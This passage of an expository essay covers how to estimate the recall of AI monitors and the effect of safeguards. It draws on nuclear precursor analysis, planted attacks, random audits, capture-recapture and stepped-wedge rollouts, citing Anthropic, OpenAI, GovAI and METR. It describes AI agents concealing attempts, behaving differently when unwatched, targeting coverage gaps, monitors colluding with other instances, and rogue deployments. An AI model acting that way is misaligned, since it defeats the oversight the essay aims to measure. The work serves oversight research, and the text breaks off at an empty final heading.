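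The NRC also scores broken equipment when no storm comes. Suppose one generator is out of order for three months, and the chance of losing grid power in that time is 1 in 200. The risk of core damage is then 0.005 × 0.002, or 1 in 100,000. With both generators working, it would have been 0.005 × 0.00004, or 1 in 5 million. The difference is an estimate of the generator's causal effect that analysts can calculate without waiting for an accident.

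A simple count of precursors would hide how much they differ in risk. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 74 precursors in ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 in 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979 to 1.6 in 10,000 for 1980–1981. The number of precursors per year had not fallen, but each was less dangerous on average. Sattison warns against reading long-term risk trends from the reports, since the models and selection rules kept changing. Hunter sees the lack of a significant upward trend in the past decade as a sign that oversight works. That is weak evidence, because two events dominate the risk and there is no comparison group without oversight.

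The same calculation could estimate the effect of an AI monitor. Suppose an agent obtains a password it should not have, and a catastrophe would then require a network rule to fail (1 in 50), a live monitor to miss the activity (1 in 10) and a later human review to miss it too (1 in 5). The near miss scores 0.0004, or 0.004 if the analyst removes the monitor from the calculation. Twenty such events a year would give 0.008 expected catastrophes with the monitor and 0.08 without it.

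That tenfold effect assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent of the monitor's. If the reviewers miss everything that the monitor misses, the score with the monitor is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the monitor only halves the risk. The calculation also assumes that the agent would obtain passwords just as often without the monitor.

AI developers lack two things that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on: a model of how accidents happen that analysts trust, and reliable reporting. Even the NRC's models mostly leave out fires or floods inside the plant. US law requires nuclear plants to report near misses, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently on site, so Sattison considers compliance virtually absolute. Anthropic, by contrast, found its 2026 incidents only when it searched its own records.

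### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether counts of minor incidents are a good enough guide to the risk of major ones. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. Critics reply that minor accidents and deaths often have different causes, and that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's data are no longer available.

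In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested whether less severe incidents predict deaths, using data from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. Each permanently disabling injury at a mine was associated with 6.6 times the odds of a fatal accident there the next year, and each incident without injury with 1.08 times the odds. Because large mines have more accidents of every kind, they also adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident. The figures then fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and the two categories of injury of intermediate severity no longer predicted deaths. Yorio and Moore caution that adjusting for size may distort the comparison between types of incident.

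*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 years of data and found no discernible link between deaths and TRIR, a common measure of workplace injuries. TRIR counts a cut hand and a death as one incident each. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, June 2026) instead measured how often workers at 31 utility and construction organisations had direct protection from high-energy hazards that can kill, such as suspended loads. Organisations with better protection had lower long-term rates of serious injury and death.

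This favours counting events by what they could have led to. It does not show that improving the measure would save lives, because well-run companies may have better protection and, for other reasons, fewer deaths. For AI, a fall in attempts to disable monitoring would be more relevant to catastrophic sabotage than a fall in mildly inappropriate answers, which would be poor evidence.

### Attempted and completed violations

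For AI agents, the easiest near misses to record are attempts that a safeguard blocks. Yu, Carroll and Bentley studied such attempts in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), using a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to avoid it. They gave the same prompts to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions: without tools, with tools and violations blocked, and with tools and violations allowed through. There were 50 prompts of each of five kinds (plain requests, ambiguous requests, requests that required arithmetic, appeals to authority and descriptions of an emergency), for a total of 1,500 runs.

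Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it attempted or completed violations in 63% of runs on plain requests and 85% on ambiguous ones. On the arithmetic prompts, it attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the bank's enforcement blocked nearly half of the model's attempted violations, and that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk.

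The researchers' advice to count attempts is sound, but the gap between 82% and 41% does not measure what the enforcement stopped, because the 41% comes from the condition in which the bank blocked nothing. The exact two-to-one ratio may come from how they pooled their runs. They report 100 runs for this comparison, which matches the two sets of 50 with tools. If the model broke the policy in 41 of 50 runs in each set, the rate was 82% in both, and the 41 completed violations would be 41% of the combined 100.

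A cleaner estimate would come from counting how many attempts an imperfect filter stops and how many get past it in the same runs. The study could not do this because it blocked every violation by design. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they tested only one kind of task, in a simulation, with prompts meant to put the models under stress. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use or newer models.

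### When flagged events fall

A fall in the number of events that a monitor flags can mean that there are fewer attempts or that the monitor detects a smaller share of them. Ignoring false alarms, the expected number of flags is λs, where λ is the number of attempts and s is the chance that the monitor detects each one. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts in a million tasks and the monitor detects 80% of them, so it flags 800 and misses 200. The flags then fall to 400. If the monitor still detects 80%, there are now 500 attempts, and undetected violations have halved to 100. If there are still 1,000 attempts, the monitor now detects only 40%, and undetected violations have tripled to 600.

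Evaluators should first check whether anyone changed what counts as a flag. Welch, Dong and colleagues describe a similar problem in construction, where injuries that led to time off work fell by as much as 92% at the largest employers between 1988 and 1999. Over roughly the same period, cases of injured people working on restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 workers, and deaths remained high. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from reclassifying injuries or under-reporting them.

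If the definition has not changed, there are three main explanations. The agent may behave better whether or not anyone is watching. It may hold back only because it expects the monitor to catch it. Or it may have become better at hiding its attempts. Two measurements can separate these explanations: a thorough check of randomly chosen activity that the monitor did not flag, and a test in which the agent believes nobody is watching.

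| Explanation | Violations in unflagged activity | Flags when the agent believes nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | Fall | Stay low |
| Deterrence | Fall | Rise |
| Concealment | Stay the same or rise | Rise |

The check needs a large sample. In the example above, reviewers who made no mistakes would find about one missed violation in 10,000 random tasks if attempts had halved, and about six if the agent had learned to hide them. The check also needs evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as network records kept on a separate system. Otherwise, an agent that can deceive both the monitor and the reviewers will appear to have improved.

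For the other test, developers could tell the agent in randomly chosen tasks that monitoring is off while leaving it on, so that no task loses protection. A rise in flags would show that the earlier improvement depended on the agent believing it was monitored. No rise would be harder to interpret, because a capable model may not believe what it is told. Whether the improvement came from deterrence matters most when an operator plans to reduce monitoring, because the deterrence would probably disappear too.

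## Testing a live monitor with planted attacks and random audits

A monitor's flags are not enough to measure its recall, the share of all harmful records that it flags. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million records of an AI agent's work and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 100 of those are harmful. The monitor's precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 10%. Its recall depends on how many harmful records are among the 9,999,000 that it did not flag and nobody reviewed. Recall is about 95% if there are 5 and about 2% if there are 5,000.

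Evaluators can estimate how many attacks a live monitor misses by planting a known number of attacks, reading a random sample of unflagged records, or comparing what two detectors find. The monitor stays on, so nobody loses protection.

### Planted attacks

Airports use this method to test baggage screeners. A screener may look at X-ray images for years without seeing a bomb, so a record of real finds is almost useless for estimating how many bombs they would miss. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software displays a message saying it was fictional, and if they clear the bag, it records a miss. The airport knows how many fictional threats it projected, so it can calculate a detection rate for each screener and each kind of threat.

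Evaluators can test a live AI monitor with planted attacks, which are made-up records of harmful behaviour inserted into the monitor's normal workload. Developers usually call these synthetic attacks. A red team writes the records, or a model generates them while playing a misaligned agent, and the evaluators keep a private list of the fakes. The recorded events never happened, so nobody is harmed if the monitor misses one. If a reviewer escalates a fake, someone with the list needs to step in before staff shut down a real system in response.

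Large developers rarely send every flag to a person. A filter first discards the flags that look like false alarms, and reviewers read what is left. Evaluators therefore need to follow each planted attack to the end of the process:

| Stage | Planted attacks left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 200 | |
| Monitor flags the record | 180 | 90% |
| Filter passes it to a person | 150 | 83% |
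| Reviewer escalates it | 135 | 90% |

The whole process catches 135 of the 200 planted attacks, or 67.5%. If the monitor sees 95% of the agent's activity, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.675, or about 64%. A developer who tested only the first stage would have reported 90%. With 200 attacks, sampling error alone gives the 67.5% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 74%.

Multiplying by coverage assumes that harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. If half of all attacks fell in the unmonitored 5%, overall recall would be 34%. This could happen by accident or because an agent learned where the monitoring stops. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company's automated monitoring of internal agents did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered that summer all happened during evaluations,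 so a score on attacks planted in monitored traffic would not have reflected them. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Whether the fakes resemble real attacks

A monitor may catch a planted attack because the attack looks artificial. Evaluators can check for this by planting harmless records made in the same way. If the monitor flags 1% of ordinary traffic but 30% of the harmless planted records, it is reacting partly to their style, and its score on the planted attacks is too high.

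Planting attacks can also make human reviewers more alert. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An airport that inserts fake threats into X-ray images all year keeps its screeners used to finding them. A developer who plants 200 attacks in one week and none for the rest of the year will probably overestimate how well reviewers detect attacks in the other weeks.

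It is harder to test whether the monitor would deliberately let attacks through. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* points out that developers often use one instance of a model to oversee another instance of the same model. If the model were misaligned and could tell planted attacks from real ones, it could flag the planted ones and let the real ones through. Anthropic tested scenarios where a misaligned monitor might want to overlook another instance's bad behaviour and saw nothing concerning, though it acknowledges that the samples were small and the scenarios probably not very realistic. OpenAI runs several monitors over each record, some of them older models, which helps as long as the older models are not misaligned in the same way.

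Anthropic's results show how much recall depends on the attacks evaluators choose. One of its monitors reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It flagged 96% of the conversations that evaluators had selected for stealth from a sabotage test, but only 72% of single made-up outputs. A second monitor also reads the prompts. It flagged every made-up transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour and all five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise, but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had identified as reckless or a security risk.

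Seven cases are too few to show that the monitor does worse on real behaviour, but an earlier version had caught 92% of the made-up transcripts and six of the seven real ones. The update raised the catch rate on the made-up transcripts but not on the real ones, so a developer who tracked only the made-up ones could have overestimated the gain.

### What developers publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what companies disclose about monitors that review an agent's actions after the fact. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such monitoring, and neither had disclosed enough for outsiders to judge how well it works. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters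 and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence of how well the monitor works if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also asks companies to make planted attacks resemble those a misaligned model might attempt, because otherwise the rates are uninformative. In the example above, coverage is 95%, 75% of planted attacks reach a person (150 of 200), and reviewers escalate 90% of those (135 of 150). Multiplying these three rates gives the overall recall of 64%.

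Anthropic's April report includes one small test of the later filters. Staff inserted the five red-team transcripts into a day of real traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on to researchers. This stage normally discards 95% of the flags it receives, so passing four of the five is strong evidence that it can distinguish attacks from ordinary false alarms. But the sample is too small to estimate recall precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%.

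Anthropic did not run the same test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly updates those filters without measuring the effect on recall. In at least two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs and the monitor flagged the deletions, but the second-stage filters did not bring them to researchers' attention. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filters concentrate on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means the process's recall varies with the kind of harm.

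In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the agents that write code inside the company. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews 99.9% of their traffic and can read everything an agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that the system had processed tens of millions of records over five months. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, many of them from red-teaming. Estimating the monitor's recall from the red-team alerts would also require the number of red-team attempts that triggered no alert.

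A later outside estimate of coverage was lower. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when the agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. This does not contradict the 99.9%, which applied to coding traffic several months earlier, but it shows that coverage depends heavily on which traffic is counted. In the worked example, coverage of 75% to 94% would give an overall recall of 51% to 63%.

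By October 2026, OpenAI had a longer process, with four automated layers before the human response (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The first layer uses probes that read a model's internal activations, and the last is an automated investigation. If an attack had to pass through all four layers to reach a person, and each layer passed on 95% of the real attacks it received, people would see 81% of them. OpenAI's evaluation programme now includes simulated attacks, recorded incidents, audits of current traffic and red-teaming.

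Publishing more detail can make monitoring easier to evade. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring relies significantly on obscurity, and it redacted some weaknesses from the public report to keep them out of future models' training data. GovAI's first recommendation could create a similar problem, because an agent could use coverage figures for each type of deployment to find where coverage is lowest. A company could publish the overall recall and give the breakdown only to an outside auditor.

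### How much time detection saves

High recall has limited value if the alert comes too late, which is why GovAI asks for the time lag. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to OpenAI's account of one real incident. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. Evaluators should therefore measure the time from a planted attack to the decision to stop the agent, even though they cancel the shutdown.

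A recall of 64% might be enough for slow or reversible harms, because an agent that attacks repeatedly will probably get caught. If each attack has an independent 64% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is 87% after two attacks and 95% after three. Anthropic similarly argues that a model which attacked at all would probably do so several times, because a model that decides at random whether to attack at each of many good opportunities cannot ensure that it attacks exactly once. Even at the attack rate that maximizes the chance of exactly one attack, that chance is only about 37%, so the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice.

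The arithmetic is correct, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. At the ideal rate, the model also has a 37% chance of never attacking, which leaves only a 26% chance of two or more attacks. Among cases with any attack, 58% have exactly one, and that share is higher at lower attack rates. The argument works better for a model that attacks often.

The argument also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but an agent that keeps using a kind of attack the monitor cannot detect will be missed every time. Anthropic presents its monitoring mainly as a defence against harms it can recover from, and the argument is reasonable only for such harms.

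### Random audits of unflagged activity

Planted attacks measure how well a process catches the kinds of harm that evaluators anticipated. Evaluators can look for other kinds by having people read a random sample of unflagged records, since drawing the sample doesn't require a theory of how an agent would misbehave.

Because serious harm is rare, a random audit may not show how much of it the monitor misses. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged records and find no harmful ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful records. Among 10 million unflagged records, that allows up to 10,000 harmful ones. If the monitor had caught 100 harmful records, its recall could be as low as about 1%.

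To show that recall is at least 80%, an audit would have to rule out more than 25 misses among the 10 million. That takes about 1.2 million clean records. At five minutes each, 3,000 records take 250 hours to read and 1.2 million take 100,000 hours.

Audits are much more useful for common problems. If 1% of unflagged records contained a milder violation, such as an agent exaggerating its results, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 cases. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about a third and to compare rates before and after a change to the monitor.

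Evaluators can also sample suspicious records more heavily and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose that 10,000 of the unflagged records scored just below the monitor's threshold, and reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the rest. If they find three harmful records in the suspicious group, each stands for about 6.7 records, so they estimate that the monitor missed 20 in that group. But if they find none in the other 1,500, the upper bound on the harmful share of the rest is 1 in 500, or about 20,000 records. Sampling this way makes the audit better at finding attacks that the monitor nearly flagged and worse at finding those it scored as harmless, which are the kind a skilled attacker would aim for.

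Reviewers can also miss harmful records. If they recognise only half of the harmful records they read, the bound doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. This is a serious concern for sabotage of research or code, where a harmful change can look like an ordinary error.

Anthropic has done some audits of this type on the models that check behaviour during training and score its automated behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses. Suppose they spent 50 hours reading 600 transcripts, at five minutes each, and chose 200 of them at random. Even if they had found no misses in those 200, the result would have been consistent with the monitor missing problems in up to 1.5% of transcripts. An audit that small can reveal a badly broken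 monitor, but it cannot put a useful limit on the rate of rare sabotage.

A cheaper option is to have a stronger model read the million records and pass only the ones it flags to human reviewers. The stronger model is then a second detector, so evaluators also need to estimate what it misses.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists solve the same problem with capture-recapture when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time. The method also works for harmful events if two detectors search the same activity independently.

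Suppose one detector finds 40 confirmed cases and another finds 30, with 24 cases in common. The first detector found 24 of the second's 30 cases, or 80%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all harmful events, the first detector catches 80% of everything, and its 40 cases imply a total of 50:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each detector found, and m is the number both found. Together the detectors found 46 different cases, so about four remain undiscovered. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 46 to 55 for the total. Both sets of cases need to be confirmed before estimating the total, because the two detectors seldom raise the same false alarms, and unshared false alarms would inflate the estimate.

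The estimate is too optimistic when the detectors share a blind spot, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Suppose there were another 50 harmful events that neither detector could detect. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, so the formula would still give 50. But the true total would be 100, and the first detector's recall would be 40% instead of 80%.

This can happen even when the detectors are not completely blind. If two detectors each catch 90% of 50 easy cases and 10% of 50 hard cases, then on average each finds 50 cases and they share 41. The formula gives a total of 61, but the real total is 100. The detectors are independent within each group, so the error arises only because the same cases are hard for both. If evaluators could sort the cases by difficulty, applying the formula to each group separately would correct the error. However, the estimate for the hard group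 would be very unstable because the detectors share so few of those cases.

The formula can also overestimate the total, which is a safer error than underestimating it. This happens when detectors share few cases because they specialise, as they may if one is good at spotting deception in an agent's reasoning and the other at spotting strange network traffic. Because overestimating is safer, there is good reason to choose detectors that use different evidence. A third detector lets analysts test whether any two of them tend to find the same cases, but no number of detectors can reveal an event that all of them miss.

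OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is a simple version of capture-recapture, with employees as the second detector. Because the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, the formula would put its recall at 100%. GovAI objects that the monitor and employees may miss the same cases, since what employees notice is probably also easy for a monitor to catch. The estimate would also be imprecise if employees had reported few cases. With 30 reports, a perfect match would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least about 90% of the cases that employees notice.

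In a random audit, reviewers read records chosen at random, so the selection cannot favour cases that are easy for the monitor. The reviewers can still miss the same kinds of attack that the monitor misses.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers choose their own planted attacks and grade their own results, so some have let outsiders examine their monitoring systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August 2026. Rein works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, which studies AI control. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They aimed to estimate how much agent activity the company monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or evade the monitoring. The estimate of 75%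 to 94% came from this exercise and describes the system as it stood on 21 July, before changes that were then in progress.

Testers from METR, Redwood Research and AISI have found gaps in the monitors of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the developers have since patched some of them. These findings help developers fix the monitors, but they do not establish a recall rate. AISI acknowledges that nobody yet has a settled way to estimate, from a set of known weaknesses, the probability that a given agent would evade a safeguard. That probability depends on whether the agent would discover the weakness, and testers often have information that an agent lacks. For example, AISI's automated search for attacks learns from the monitor's reactions to each attempt, which a deployed agent could not do.

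METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an example of how large this difference can be. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and got past it with modest effort. But the monitors did not see the researcher's private notes and brainstorming. METR judged that they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had. It therefore judged that evasion would be very hard for the models of the time, which had to do their difficult reasoning in text that monitors could read.

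The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

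METR found that the monitoring systems at four companies had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. This evidence is useful because it comes from actual misbehaviour, whereas planted attacks rely on evaluators' guesses about how a model would misbehave. But like any count of flags, the number of cases caught does not show how many were missed, and METR based its conclusion about rogue deployments on its judgement of many kinds of evidence, not on measured recall.

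The terms of the exercise also limit how far outsiders can rely on it. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. The companies could not veto the final report, but METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

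## Adding safeguards in random order: stepped-wedge rollouts

Planted attacks and audits show how much a monitor catches, but not how agents and staff behave once it can interrupt their work. A developer can find that out by comparing teams that have the monitor with teams that don't have it yet. In a stepped-wedge rollout, every group starts without the new measure and eventually gets it, and a random draw sets the order. A schedule for eight teams and four steps looks like this:

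| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams 1 and 2 | off | on | on | on | on |
| Teams 3 and 4 | off | off | on | on | on |
| Teams 5 and 6 | off | off | off | on | on |
| Teams 7 and 8 | off | off | off | off | on |

The standard model comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

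Yᵢⱼ is the average outcome for team i in period j, such as the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule, and μ is a baseline level. The team effect αᵢ accounts for consistent differences between teams in how often violations occur, and the period effect βⱼ accounts for changes over time that affect every team. Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the team has the monitor in that period and 0 if not, so θ is the monitor's effect. The last term is random error.

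Leaving out the period effects can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose the monitor does nothing, but a better model arrives before period 3 and halves the violation rate in every team, from 2% to 1%. An analyst who compares each team only with its own past will find an average fall of 0.73 percentage points and attribute it to the monitor. Comparing teams within the same period will correctly show no difference.

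That comparison is fair only if, without the monitor, violation rates would have changed in the same way in the early and late teams. Managers who choose the order might start with the teams that worry them most, or with the ones that cooperate most readily, and either group's rates could already have been changing differently from those of the other teams. The team effects correct for constant differences between teams but not for different trends. A random draw doesn't favour any team. It can still produce an unlucky order, but the analyst can calculate how often chance alone would produce a result as large as the one observed.

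Some rollouts use an order that is only close to random. tacticalscience, in *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*, summarises a year-long trial in which 1,843 officers in the English police force of Avon and Somerset took a new course when their refresher training fell due. Afterwards, they were 8–11% less likely to use force in a given week. The due dates probably had little to do with how officers behaved, but choosing the order at random would have removed that doubt.

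### A vaccine against a cancer that takes decades

The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study, one of the earliest stepped-wedge trials, targeted an outcome that was rare and very slow to appear. It set out to learn how well vaccinating infants against hepatitis B would prevent liver cancer, which chronic infection can cause in adulthood. According to Whittle, in *20 years into the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study*, the country had about a million people in the 1980s, and 23 in 100,000 men developed liver cancer each year. At that rate, 31,000 unvaccinated men would have only about seven cases a year, and the same number of young men would have fewer.

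The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine one zone at a time between 1986 and 1990 (Montesano, *Preventing primary liver cancer*, 2011). The study allocated about 125,000 infants by area to vaccination or no vaccination (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*, 2014). The country set up a national cancer registry in 1986 to record cases (Bah, Carrieri and colleagues, *20-Years of Population-Based Cancer Registration in Hepatitis B and Liver Cancer Prevention*, 2013).

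Results on chronic infection came quickly. *Strategies for prevention of gastrointestinal cancers in developing countries*, a systematic review, lists follow-ups at 3, 4, 9 and 15 years that found 94–97% fewer chronic carriers among the vaccinated. When Peto and colleagues tested young adults aged 17 to 22, 0.8% of the vaccinated and 12.4% of the unvaccinated were carriers, a reduction of 94% (95% confidence interval 77% to 99%).

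The cancer result has taken far longer. The planners expected to wait 30 to 35 years for it, according to *Hepatitis B serology testing and vaccination for Gambian healthcare workers*. A 2022 review, *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, expected a statistically significant difference from 2017 onwards but noted that the outcomes were still unreported. Whittle's timetable ran to 2035. *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)*, a planning paper from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, also acknowledges that appointing a liver specialist to lead the project exposed problems with the quality of diagnosis. So after more than three decades, the case that the vaccine prevents cancer in the Gambia still rests mainly on a surrogate outcome, though its link to the disease is well understood.

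The Gambian trial can still produce a cancer result because it still has a comparison group. The national programme that followed vaccinated infants, so most people who had missed the vaccine as babies remained unvaccinated. Once every team has an AI monitor, no current tasks are left unmonitored for comparison. But an agent's past work can still cause harm later, for example if it hid a flaw in code that the company still uses. The developer could follow monitored and unmonitored code for years if its records show which is which. In The Gambia, Peto and colleagues could link only 753 of their 2,670 participants (28%) to their vaccination records.

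### The Chicago police training study

A rollout with much faster outcomes shows how easily the analysis can go wrong. Procedural justice training teaches police officers to emphasise respect, neutrality and transparency when they use their authority. The Chicago Police Department phased it in from January 2012, typically as a one-day course, and gave officers random training dates. George Wood, Tom Tyler and Andrew Papachristos compared trained officers with those still waiting. The Law Society of Ireland's *Procedural justice training reduces police-public conflict in Chicago* (2020) reported that they found 10% fewer complaints and 6.4% less use of force among 8,480 officers over two years. Northwestern University's *Police training reduced complaints and use of force against civilians* (2020) presented the course as a promising strategy for other communities.

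The economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna then found a statistical error in the original analysis, which had not accounted for the different sizes of the groups that trained in different months. In the data they later used, these groups ranged from 3 officers to 575, and a large group receives more complaints than a small one regardless of the training. The two economists and the original team published a joint correction, *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* (Wood, Tyler and colleagues, 2021). It concluded that the error had inflated the estimates, and that the data gave suggestive evidence of less force but no significant evidence of fewer complaints.

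The corrected estimates were imprecise, so Roth and Sant'Anna developed a more efficient method. In its simplest form, with one group trained and another still waiting, the estimate is:

effect = (difference after training) − β × (difference before training)

Difference-in-differences, the usual method, sets β to 1, which subtracts all of any earlier difference between the groups. When the dates are random, the earlier difference is zero on average, so any fixed β gives an unbiased estimate, and the analyst can use the data to estimate which β gives the least noise. Suppose the trained group had 6 complaints per 100 officers before training and 5.2 afterwards, while the waiting group had 5 both times. With β = 1, the training appears to prevent 0.8 complaints per 100 officers. If past complaints predict future ones only weakly, the best β might be 0.2, which makes the estimated effect zero.

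In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), Roth and Sant'Anna applied both methods to 5,537 officers over 72 months:

| Outcome | Method used for the correction | More efficient method |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to +1%) | −5% (−13% to +4%) |
| Use of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 10% and 6.4%, because they are percentages of the average in the year before the pilot and the sample is smaller and runs longer than the original one. The biggest change was in the certainty of the estimates. A fall in complaints of more than 13% now looks unlikely, and the effect on force could be anywhere from close to zero to about 30%.

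Roth and Sant'Anna also ran a permutation test, which reshuffles the training dates many times and counts how often the reshuffled dates give a result as large as the real one. For use of force, this happened in 2% to 8% of reshuffles, depending on how they averaged the effects. Another reason for caution is that some officers may have volunteered for training before their assigned date, especially near the end, and the data don't record who did. Without the officers who trained in the final year, the estimated fall in force was smaller and no longer significant.

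### Effects that change over time

Unequal group sizes caused the Chicago error, but many staggered rollouts have a different problem that the standard model can hide. The model contains a single θ, so it assumes that a measure works equally well from its first day to its last. Suppose team A gets a monitor in period 2 and team B in period 3. The monitor prevents 10 violations in its first period and 40 in its second, as staff learn to act on its alerts, and nothing else changes:

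| Violations | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Team B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A regression with fixed team effects, period effects and one treatment effect estimates that the monitor adds 5 violations. This is the average of two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, A falls by 10 while B stays the same, which gives −10. Between periods 2 and 3, B falls by 10 while A falls by 30, which gives +20. The second comparison is faulty because it uses A to estimate what would have happened to B without the monitor, when A already has the monitor and its effect there is still growing.

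The error is more dangerous when the effect fades, as it might if agents learn to avoid the monitor. If the monitor prevents 40 violations in its first period and only 10 in its second, the same regression gives an effect of −55, a larger benefit than the monitor had in either period. Heagerty and Magnus, in *Stepped-Wedge Designs*, a chapter of a US guide to clinical trials, warn that assuming a constant effect causes bias when the real effect varies with time since the intervention began. They add that similar caution applies if the effect varies with calendar time.

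The newer methods, including both used in the Chicago re-analysis, use as comparisons only groups that have not yet received the measure, or those that receive it last, and then average the results explicitly. They therefore use less of the data. In the example, they keep only the first comparison, which does not measure the monitor's effect in its second period. In the eight-team schedule, period 5 has no unmonitored teams left, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

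### AI review of body-camera footage

Researchers can also add monitoring to a randomly chosen group and leave a comparison group without it for the whole trial. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials in large US police agencies, in which AI reviewed footage from officers' body cameras. Staff normally have time to watch only a fraction of this footage, so leaving the comparison officers without AI review did not remove any protection the public already had.

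In an agency under a consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement), significantly fewer interactions fell below professional standards. In an agency without outside oversight, the share of highly professional interactions rose. These results are encouraging, but a different outcome improved in each agency, which is weaker evidence than the same outcome improving in both. The study suggests that organisational context shapes the effect, but any two agencies differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the consent decree caused the difference in results.

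The trials are a more direct precedent for AI developers than Chicago. They added a safeguard to an existing system to test whether review changes behaviour, and their outcomes were common enough to measure.

### A rollout for an AI developer

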